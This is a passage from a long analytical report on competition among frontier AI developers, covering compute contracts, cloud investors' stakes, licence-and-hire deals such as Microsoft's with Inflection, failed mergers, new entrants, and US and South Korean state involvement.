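The opposing argument is that developers now depend on cloud investors through compute rather than ownership, and that this dependence is more dangerous. Developers must pay fixed sums for years to come, while many of their customers can leave at short notice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases by October 2026. Its firm contracts with customers were worth only about $10.8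 billion as of June.

A rough calculation shows when this would matter. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, it would receive about $272 billion over four years. It has said that about $448 billion of its commitments fall due before the end of 2030, so it would be $176 billion short before paying its staff. It had $112 billion in cash before the listing, and raised about $81 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private placement. That would cover the shortfall and leave a little over $40 billion for everything else.

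Anthropic could therefore survive a long period without growth, but probably not a steep fall. If revenue dropped by a third and stayed there, the shortfall would reach about $267 billion, more than all that cash. Anthropic would have to ask its suppliers for easier terms or find new investors in a bad market. The suppliers could then ask for exclusivity, a licence to its models or more shares. If their position were strong enough, they could even ask the founders to give up control. But several suppliers would have to agree on a rescue, and rivals such as Amazon and Google might each prefer that Anthropic stay independent rather than be taken over by the other.

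On the evidence up to December 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not control the developers they fund. The exclusive terms that came closest to giving them control have ended, and Anthropic's share structure would block a takeover by vote. The developers' independence now depends on their revenue. While it grows quickly, their supply contracts are mostly just an expense, but in a slump the contracts could give suppliers influence they don't have through their shares.

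### Stakes in rival developers

Even an investor without control may have less reason to compete. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and it owns 13.4% of Anthropic. Suppose Google raises Gemini's price and some customers leave. If 30% of them switch to Claude, and each customer is worth as much profit to Anthropic as to Google, then for every dollar of profit that Google loses it gets back

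0.134 × 0.30 ≈ $0.04

through its shares. If Google owned all of Anthropic, it would recover 30 cents. A stake of this size therefore weakens Google's incentive to hold prices down only slightly. Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI would return about 8 cents on the same assumptions.

Other payments add to the effect. Google keeps a fee when a customer buys Claude through its cloud. It may also sell Anthropic more compute to serve the customers who switch, although this brings Google no extra revenue while Anthropic is using less than the minimum it has to pay for.

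Amazon's position is different because it has invested in two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. As a shareholder, it would gain if they stopped undercutting each other, but it does not set either company's prices and has no vote at Anthropic. As a cloud provider, it may prefer lower prices, since these attract more users and so increase demand for its data centres. Economists disagree about how much investors with shares in several rivals soften competition. The longest-running dispute concerns American airlines, where the same large funds own part of most carriers. Unlike most airline investors, Amazon also supplies the companies it invests in and sells their products, so settling that dispute would reveal little about Amazon's effect on competition.

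Cloud providers' access to developers' business information is probably a more serious concern than prices. The FTC found that at least one provider could see its partner's customer numbers and revenue trends, even when the partners had fewer overlapping interests. If Amazon or Microsoft now has similar access at both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could learn how many chips each developer expects to need and how fast each is growing. It could use this information to bargain with both, or to decide when to launch a competing model. Confidentiality rules inside the provider would reduce the risk, but the public versions of the contracts omit too much to show how strict those rules are.

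Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened its inquiry, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. One such conflict could affect new frontier developers, which would need tens of billions of dollars and many chips. The companies best able to supply both already own shares in the firms these newcomers would compete with.

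## Whether takeovers and hiring deals remove rivals faster than new ones appear

The most consequential merger of frontier research teams so far took place within Google, which in April 2023 combined Google Brain, its in-house AI laboratory, with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014. Google's parent, Alphabet, already owned both, so the merger reduced the number of research teams by one without changing the number of owners.

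Brain began in 2011 as a project of Google engineers, and its researchers helped invent the transformer. DeepMind, founded a year earlier, was best known for AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. By 2022 each group was training its own large language models. They had also developed an internal rivalry, according to The Next Web.

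OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it harder for Google to justify duplicating work at DeepMind and Brain. Alba and Love (2023), in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, describe the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote to staff that the work now needed greater speed and simpler decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). The need to pool chips was probably another reason. If Google could spare 20,000 chips for language models and gave half to each laboratory, neither could attempt the training run that all 20,000 would allow, and both would pay for many of the same experiments. Google, though one of the richest companies, faced the same costs that make it hard for separate companies to survive.

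Hassabis took charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind, with a leadership team from both groups, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). Android Central's *Google to accelerate AI efforts with newly combined team* (2023) reported that Jeff Dean, who had run Google's research division, became Google's chief scientist and reported directly to its chief executive. In December 2023 Google released Gemini, the successor to the two groups' separate models. Google is now one of the three leading developers, though nobody can say how it would have done with two laboratories. The merger ended a second line of research but did not reduce the number of independent developers, because Google already decided what both groups released.

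### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection removed an independent developer, although Microsoft never bought the company. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. It trained its own models and ran Pi, a chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the deal and describes its parts in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

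Microsoft first offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost all accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Microsoft also paid for a licence to Inflection's technology, so that the new employees could keep using what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still sell the same technology to others. In return for a further payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed that some of its new employees would help Inflection for a while. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters.

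Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million in cash, according to Hu and Varghese in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes report in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* that most of that was for the licence. A source told Fast Company Middle East that the total probably exceeded $1 billion once the new employees' pay was included.

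Inflection used the licence fee to pay investors. Hu and Varghese's source put the return at 1.5 times the original investment, while Fast Company Middle East applies that figure to the first funding round. The second account is more plausible because, at that rate, $650 million would cover about $433 million of investment, and Inflection had raised roughly $1.5 billion, some of it from Microsoft.

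An outright purchase would have included a second chatbot, Pi's users and another trademark, which Microsoft told the CMA it did not need because it already had its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also argued that it had merely hired people who chose to resign. The CMA disagreed, and its reasoning explains why these deals can be so damaging to a start-up. AI technology dates quickly, so a model loses its value unless the people who understand it keep improving it. Microsoft had acquired a team with shared projects and working habits, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of strangers.

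What remained of Inflection had a new chief executive and a new business, adapting AI for companies. In August 2024 it limited how many free messages Pi's users could send in order to save computing power. It also let them export their conversations.

The deal caused little loss of competition, and the CMA cleared it. The CMA found that Pi was about as accurate as many rivals but had failed to keep adding users. In February 2024, Pi had at most 5% of UK visits to chatbot websites, while Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60% to 70%. Business customers who had looked at Inflection's models named no advantage over those of established suppliers.

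The deal also gave Microsoft a model-building team of its own, led by Suleyman, and by June 2026 Microsoft was releasing its own models as a hedge against OpenAI. A count of companies would show the loss of an independent start-up with few customers, but not that Microsoft, which had relied on its partner's research, had become a potential competitor to OpenAI.

### Copies of the Inflection deal

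Other large companies soon made deals of the same form, most of them at much higher prices. The table lists the prices reported in the news.

| Start-up | Date | Buyer | Price | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft | About $650m | A supplier of AI to businesses; Pi, with limits on free use |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon | About $330m | A small company selling tools that automate office software |
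| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google | About $2.7bn | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Windsurf | July 2025 | Google | About $2.4bn | The coding product and most of the staff, which Cognition bought within days |
| Groq | December 2025 | Nvidia | About $20bn | A cloud service under a new chief executive |

None of these deals removed one of the leading developers. Adept built models that operate other software. Character.AI trained language models for conversation with invented characters, and after the deal it said it would rely more on other companies' models. Windsurf made a coding tool. Groq (unrelated to Musk's Grok) designed chips for running models, so that deal mattered mainly to developers looking for an alternative to Nvidia.

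The deals did strengthen companies that were already strong. Google's payment to Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left Google in 2021, to help lead Gemini. Windsurf had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion, but the agreement collapsed, and its chief executive and some of its researchers went to Google instead. Its other employees ended up at Cognition, which now adapts other developers' open-weight models for programming.

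In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its own AI research. Scale had supplied Meta's rivals, several of which then cut back their business with it.

There is an argument that such deals increase the number of new developers, because people are readier to start or fund a laboratory if they can recover something when it fails. Suppose that a start-up costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of becoming a developer worth $8 billion. Its expected value is $800 million, so nobody should fund it. If a large company will pay $300 million for the team whenever the start-up fails, the expected value becomes

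0.1 × $8bn + 0.9 × $0.3bn = $1.07bn,

and the investment is just worth making. The same arithmetic means that nine out of ten such start-ups end up inside a larger company. The deals can encourage entry and still feed most of the entrants' researchers to incumbents.

### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued the two companies together at about $1.25 trillion. Musk already ran both, so the deal removed no rival, but it gave a struggling developer a richer parent company. xAI was paying for enormous data centres with money from private investors, whereas SpaceX had a profitable rocket and satellite business and would sell shares to the public in June.

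SpaceX then bought Anysphere, the San Francisco start-up that makes the popular AI coding assistant Cursor. SpaceX had announced in April that it could either buy the company for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it (WTOP, 2026). It decided to buy Anysphere a few days after SpaceX shares began trading. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing that Verdict (2026) cites.

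SpaceX's AI business, by then called SpaceXAI, had few business customers and had been through job cuts and reorganisations, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor had such customers but needed chips. It had started training models with SpaceXAI in April, and said on the day the deal closed that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger and cheaper models. Cursor presented Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early result of the partnership.

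The deal is therefore a better example of a weaker developer gaining the means to compete than of a rival disappearing. Cursor mainly sold a product that ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But it had begun to make its own models, and its many customers and large amount of data made it one of the more plausible candidates to become a frontier developer later. The acquisition removed that possibility. It also gave SpaceX a product that offers its competitors' models, where it could one day feature Grok most prominently. It is doubtful that SpaceX gained enough of an advantage to justify the $60 billion price. The Next Web notes that businesses have been moving to open-source coding tools that send each task to a cheaper model, which makes any single assistant easier to replace.

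Cohere's combination with Aleph Alpha, also in 2026, joined two developers that were well behind the leaders. Cohere, in Toronto, sells models to businesses and governments. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once Germany's main hope for a national AI champion, but in 2024 it shifted from competing on large language models to helping organisations use AI. The combination left European governments that want a non-American supplier with one fewer company to choose from. It did not change competition at the frontier, unless the larger company can now afford training runs that neither could before.

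### Mergers that failed

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it held talks with Anthropic about combining the two companies. This merger would have changed the frontier more than any other, but the talks never quite became serious. *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* (Drew) reports testimony about them from Ilya Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. He said under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Anthropic was excited at first, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have taken charge of OpenAI under the deal.

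Sutskever blamed "practical obstacles" for the merger's failure. Marketing AI Institute suggests these were probably the two companies' agreements with their investors. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI, while Google had invested in Anthropic and Amazon had agreed to do so two months earlier. Each would have had to accept that its partner's technology belonged partly to a competitor's partner. If so, cloud partnerships helped keep the two developers separate. Sutskever also testified that a fellow director, Helen Toner, had suggested the merger, but Toner publicly disputed his account.

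If the talks had succeeded, two of today's three leading developers would now be a single company. In a market of three equal firms, a merger of two raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 3,333 to 5,556. The outcome depended on a handful of directors over a few days, with no government involvement and little outside scrutiny. This is a reason not to read too much into the absence of such a merger.

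In February 2025, Musk led a group of investors, including xAI, in a public $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit organisation that controlled OpenAI. The deal would have put two frontier developers under one person's control. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer within days, and its chairman said OpenAI was not for sale (Ghaffary and Metz 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*). In its letter, the board also questioned whether the bid was genuine, given the conditions attached, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*. Musk offered to withdraw if OpenAI stopped converting into a more conventional company, so he may have cared more about blocking the change, or making it more expensive, than about buying OpenAI.

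The bid failed partly because of OpenAI's structure. A bidder for an ordinary public company can bypass the directors and offer to buy shares directly from their owners, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. The other leaders have different defences with a similar effect. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, and Anthropic's founders have their special share. Nobody can take over any of the three against the wishes of the people in charge, so a merger would require their consent, financial distress or a government order.

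### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something like a voluntary merger. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety.

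The clause leaves almost every decision to OpenAI. It names nobody else to judge whether a rival shares the right values or how likely the rival is to succeed, and it leaves the form of the help to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI might lend researchers and chips while remaining a separate company, or it might give up its own models. Either way, the frontier would lose an independent competitor just as AI was about to become most powerful.

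In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that does not include this commitment to step aside (Euronews, 2026). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a promise to co-operate, which developers can do while remaining independent.

However, OpenAI still had the charter's full text, including the clause, on its website in June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared. In the charter, published in 2018, OpenAI treated competition near AGI as a danger that it might have to end by leaving the race. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead said competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and proposed shared safety standards under which competition would continue.

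OpenAI's financial obligations also make its old promise harder to keep. In 2018 it was a small nonprofit laboratory. It now has investors who expect a return and contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, and it could not easily hand its staff and chips to a rival while paying for those contracts. The promise is weak evidence that the leading developers would ever combine voluntarily.

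### Founders who leave

Senior researchers kept leaving large companies to found start-ups while those companies were absorbing existing ones. Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Within a year investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines in February 2025 and soon raised $2 billion. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI, which also raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. Yann LeCun left Meta that year to start a company pursuing an alternative to language models.

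Some of these people have since returned to established developers. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. It also hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. In January 2026 two more of that company's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Such hires do not need a licence or a waiver, and competition authorities have little reason to notice them. Yet three departures can harm a laboratory as much as a takeover if its main asset is a dozen well-known researchers.

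Compute is an even greater obstacle. Thinking Machines and Reflection AI each raised $2 billion, which would pay for less than three weeks of compute at the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because part of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers that the new companies do not have. Still, a newcomer that wants to train at the same scale needs either much more money or a method that uses far less compute. LeCun and Sutskever are both betting in part on new methods.

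China produced the larger group of successful newcomers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun all started in 2023, joining slightly older companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax. Two other start-ups from 2023 scaled back. 01.AI, founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, had a model near the top of an international ranking in October 2024. A few months later it stopped training the largest models and set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and Lee argued that only the biggest technology companies could afford to keep training them. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine. But Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave them a source of money that did not depend on a larger technology company.

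### Counting exits and entries

Whether new developers have outnumbered the lost ones depends on who counts as a frontier developer. The tally below uses a fairly loose standard. A company enters when it releases a general-purpose language model, trained from scratch, that roughly matches the best public model of a year earlier. It exits when it stops training such models or can no longer make its own decisions about them. The tally covers companies whose main business is AI, not conglomerates such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are already in the tally when it begins. Some of the dates are judgement calls, because developers choose which test results to publish.

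| Date | Event | Change in independent developers | Total change since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google merges Brain and DeepMind | 0 (one team fewer) | 0 |
| November 2023 | xAI and Inflection release qualifying models | +2 | +2 |
| February 2024 | Mistral releases Mistral Large | +1 | +3 |
| March 2024 | Inflection's team moves to Microsoft | −1 | +2 |
| October 2024 | 01.AI releases Yi-Lightning | +1 | +3 |
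| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | +1 | +4 |
| January 2025 | 01.AI gives up the largest models | −1 | +3 |
| January 2025 | Moonshot and MiniMax release qualifying models | +2 | +5 |
| July 2025 | Z.ai releases GLM-4.5 | +1 | +6 |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | 0 | +6 |
| August 2026 | SpaceX buys Cursor | 0 | +6 |

Eight developers entered and two exited, so takeovers and hiring deals have not removed developers faster than new ones appeared. Only Inflection exited through a licence-and-hire deal, and no deal in the table combined two companies that met the standard. Including the conglomerates would strengthen this result, since several of them began releasing competitive models in the same period.

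The total overstates competition in one respect, because it still counts companies that keep training models but fall further behind. Among the top three developers, falling behind has so far displaced companies more often than takeovers have. xAI entered the top three in 2024 but had dropped out by 2026 because its models fell behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. SpaceX bought it afterwards, as a possible remedy.

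Five of the eight entrants are Chinese, and four of those remain. Of the other three, Mistral is still independent, xAI has become part of SpaceX, and Inflection has stopped. American companies and government agencies that will not use Chinese models have therefore gained only two suppliers since January 2023, and one of them, xAI, had Musk's fortune behind it from the beginning.

The eight entrants were also founded around the same time, all by the end of July 2023, when the most expensive training runs cost tens of millions of dollars. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI started later and have to catch up with developers that spend that much on compute in a day.

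## Whether state-backed projects merge developers or add new ones

Few private investors can now fund a new frontier developer, but a government could. It could also push existing developers to merge. The phrase "national AI project" can refer to at least four kinds of action, and each affects the number of independent developers differently.

| What the state does | Example | Effect on independent developers |
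|---|---|---|
| Funds a new developer | Abu Dhabi's Falcon models | One more, while the funding lasts |
| Chooses among existing developers | South Korea's model contest | More at first, then fewer with state support |
| Takes shares | The Sanders bill in the US | The same number of companies, with one owner in common |
| Directs private companies | US export controls on Anthropic's models | The same number, with less control over release |

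### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

Stargate, which President Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, is a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI, with a planned cost of $500 billion over four years. Its first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud provider Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund with state backing. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and The Information reported at the time that each would contribute $19 billion. The US government took no shares and promised no money, although Trump offered to use emergency powers to get the sites electricity sooner.

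Stargate made an existing developer, OpenAI, more independent rather than creating a new one. On the day the project was announced, Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity, so OpenAI could order from Oracle on a scale that Microsoft had been unwilling to match. The White House mostly contributed publicity, and its involvement did not stop Google, Anthropic or xAI from building their own data centres.

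The Genesis Mission is a government project that Trump created by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Department of Energy must connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in a single platform, where AI systems can design experiments and test hypotheses. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

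In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. None of them had to merge or stop working with the others. The mission is meant to produce scientific tools and has not added a rival to the leading general-purpose models. It could still affect competition if one developer later got better access to the laboratories' data than the others, since much of that data is not public.

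### Two plans for public shares

By mid-2026 the Trump administration had taken stakes in many companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted about 20, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* put the number of announced deals at about 30. The best known is a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which the government bought with grant money that Congress had already approved.

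In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in shares, that would give the public a 50% stake in each company. It would apply to companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission would hold the shares in a fund and vote them. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes the commission's task as blocking decisions that hurt Americans and pushing for ones that help them.

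The bill would not merge any companies, and one clause would require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them. Google's AI laboratory, for example, would no longer belong to the company that sells search advertising. The laboratory would be more independent, but it would lose the advertising revenue that could keep it at the frontier in a slump.

New developers would also be harder to finance. Any newcomer that reached the sales threshold would owe the tax too, Newsday reports, and the threshold is low for this industry. Anthropic took in almost $200 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a start-up costs $1 billion and would be worth $8 billion if it succeeded, investors break even when its chance of success is one in eight. If they had to give up half the shares on success, that chance would have to be one in four.

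Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. These payments would total about $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund's value. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same amount, so the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion in August. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable.

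OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that every leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's own 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman took the idea to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that he also met Sanders and told him he supported public shareholding but could not accept a 50% stake.

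Trump liked the general idea and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible companies. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out", and a month later Anthropic, Google and Meta had shown no sign of contributing shares. Anthropic had argued for investment accounts that would give households a share of AI's gains without requiring the government to become a shareholder in the company.

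A stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favour one competitor. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* points out that officials would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a political move to win the administration's favour. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, expects government shareholding to protect incumbents and notes that Washington has never taken stakes in an industry's most dominant firms.

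Supporters think the democratic benefits are worth the risk. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026) argues that seizing half a company's stock would breach the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. According to Ma (2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned of a fusion of corporations and government but conceded that the Sanders plan appeals even to conservatives.

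There is no public record of either plan taking effect by early December 2026. Roll Call considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. OpenAI's talks were at an early stage in July, and a deal would probably also need a new law. Interest in the wider idea has continued. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reported in late October that progressives, looking ahead to the 2028 election, were already considering how to use federal stakes in companies for their own goals.

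### How equal stakes could work like a merger

If the government owned the same share of every developer, it would have little to gain when one of them beat another. Suppose developer A could cut its price and earn an extra $100 million a year by taking customers from B and C, whose profits would fall by $150 million in total. A's private owners would want the cut. A government with 5% of each company would gain $5 million from A and lose $7.5 million on B and C. With 50% of each, it would gain $50 million and lose $75 million. The government would lose money overall with either stake, so its influence on the decision would depend on whether it had enough votes to stop the cut.

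The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a way to estimate this in 2000. They assumed that a company's managers serve each shareholder in proportion to that shareholder's votes. If the state owns a fraction s of every developer, with matching votes, and all other owners hold shares in only one developer, then

λ = s² / (s² + the sum of the other owners' squared shares).

Here λ is how much A's managers value a dollar of a rival's profit compared with a dollar of A's own. At 0 they ignore rivals' profits, and at 1 they behave as if the companies had merged. In the example, they cut the price only if 100 is greater than 150 × λ, that is, if λ is below two-thirds.

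| State's stake in each developer | Other owners of each developer | λ | Does A cut its price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, without votes | Any | 0 | Yes |
| 5%, with votes | 95 owners with 1% each | 0.21 | Yes |
| 50%, with votes | One owner with 50% | 0.50 | Yes |
| 50%, with votes | 50 owners with 1% each | 0.98 | No |

A stake like the one OpenAI proposed would have little effect on prices, particularly if it carried no votes. Owning half of every company would have almost the same effect as a merger if the remaining shares were widely held. A large private shareholder with an interest in only one developer would reduce that effect.

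The formula leaves out two things that would weaken the effect. First, founders often have extra votes. If the commission received half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, and the founders' special share kept its 50.1% of the general vote, the commission would have only about a quarter of the vote. Second, the state may want something other than profit, since the people who own the fund also pay for AI. A commission might welcome a price cut that cost its fund money, but if it had promised every voter $1,000 a year, it would be under pressure to keep profits high.

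A commission with enough votes at every developer could block the same kind of research or release everywhere, which is probably a bigger issue than prices. Sanders wants it to have this power so that the public can "stand up and say no" to harmful projects. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* treats the same power as a danger. The seven members would gain a veto over all the developers, even though the companies would keep their names, staff and customers and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would not change.

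### Pressure on individual companies

The US government put pressure on developers in 2026 without owning shares in them. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It then wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

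In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. One, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets a company appeal directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic challenged the other designation before a trial judge in San Francisco, and the two courts reached opposite conclusions.

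In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", and noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with a company it called a potential saboteur. In September the Washington court upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

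On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

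The designation has a limited reach. MeriTalk reported that while the lawsuits continued in the spring, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for anything else. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, many times the $200 million ceiling on its old Pentagon contract, so it could afford to refuse. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have had to comply.

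Hegseth also issued a much more dangerous order, which Lin blocked, barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are military contractors, and Anthropic relies on them for much of its compute and many of its customers. Read literally, the order could have put one of the three leading developers out of business without a purchase, a merger or a vote in Congress.

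In June 2026 the US government also placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had to disable them worldwide for most of the month, and access returned at the start of July. Tom's Hardware describes these as the first US export controls on an AI model; earlier ones covered hardware.

A few days before Anthropic's customers got their access back, OpenAI postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review. Submission was voluntary, but a developer that depends on the government for export permission and contracts may find it hard to decline.

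Neither measure reduced the number of developers, but both moved part of the decision about release from the companies to the government. Such measures can also change which developers lead. Customers that lost access to Fable 5 in June could turn to OpenAI or Google, and some may not have returned. If officials apply such controls unevenly, they favor some developers over others, even if they don't intend to.

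### South Korea's contest

South Korea's government openly chooses which developers to support. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams from 15 applicants to build national AI models from scratch. They were LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the internet company Naver, the AI subsidiary of the games company NC, and the start-up Upstage. The government helps pay for their chips, data and researchers, and planned to spend about 530 billion won ($380 million) by 2027. It reviews the teams about every six months and withdraws support from the weakest, aiming to finish with two.

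In the first review, in January 2026, test results counted for 40 points, experts' judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. LG came first, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced, while NC AI was eliminated for its low score. Naver scored well enough to stay, but the ministry disqualified it because its model used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry had expected to remove only one team, so in February it added another start-up, Motif Technologies. This left four teams for a second review, scheduled for August.

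The contest has kept more Korean companies training large models than the domestic market would probably have supported. Eliminated teams lose their subsidy, but their companies stay open, and Naver can carry on with its own money. But the ministry set a modest target of models that reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. In January, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked LG's entry seventh among open-weight models. It was the strongest of the five entries but well behind the closed models of the leading American companies.

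The budget helps explain the gap. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, $380 million pays for less than four days of compute. The originality rule matters more for independence than for performance. A team that built on Qwen could have produced a better model with the same money, but Korea would then have relied on Alibaba for its next model.

### China, Europe and Abu Dhabi

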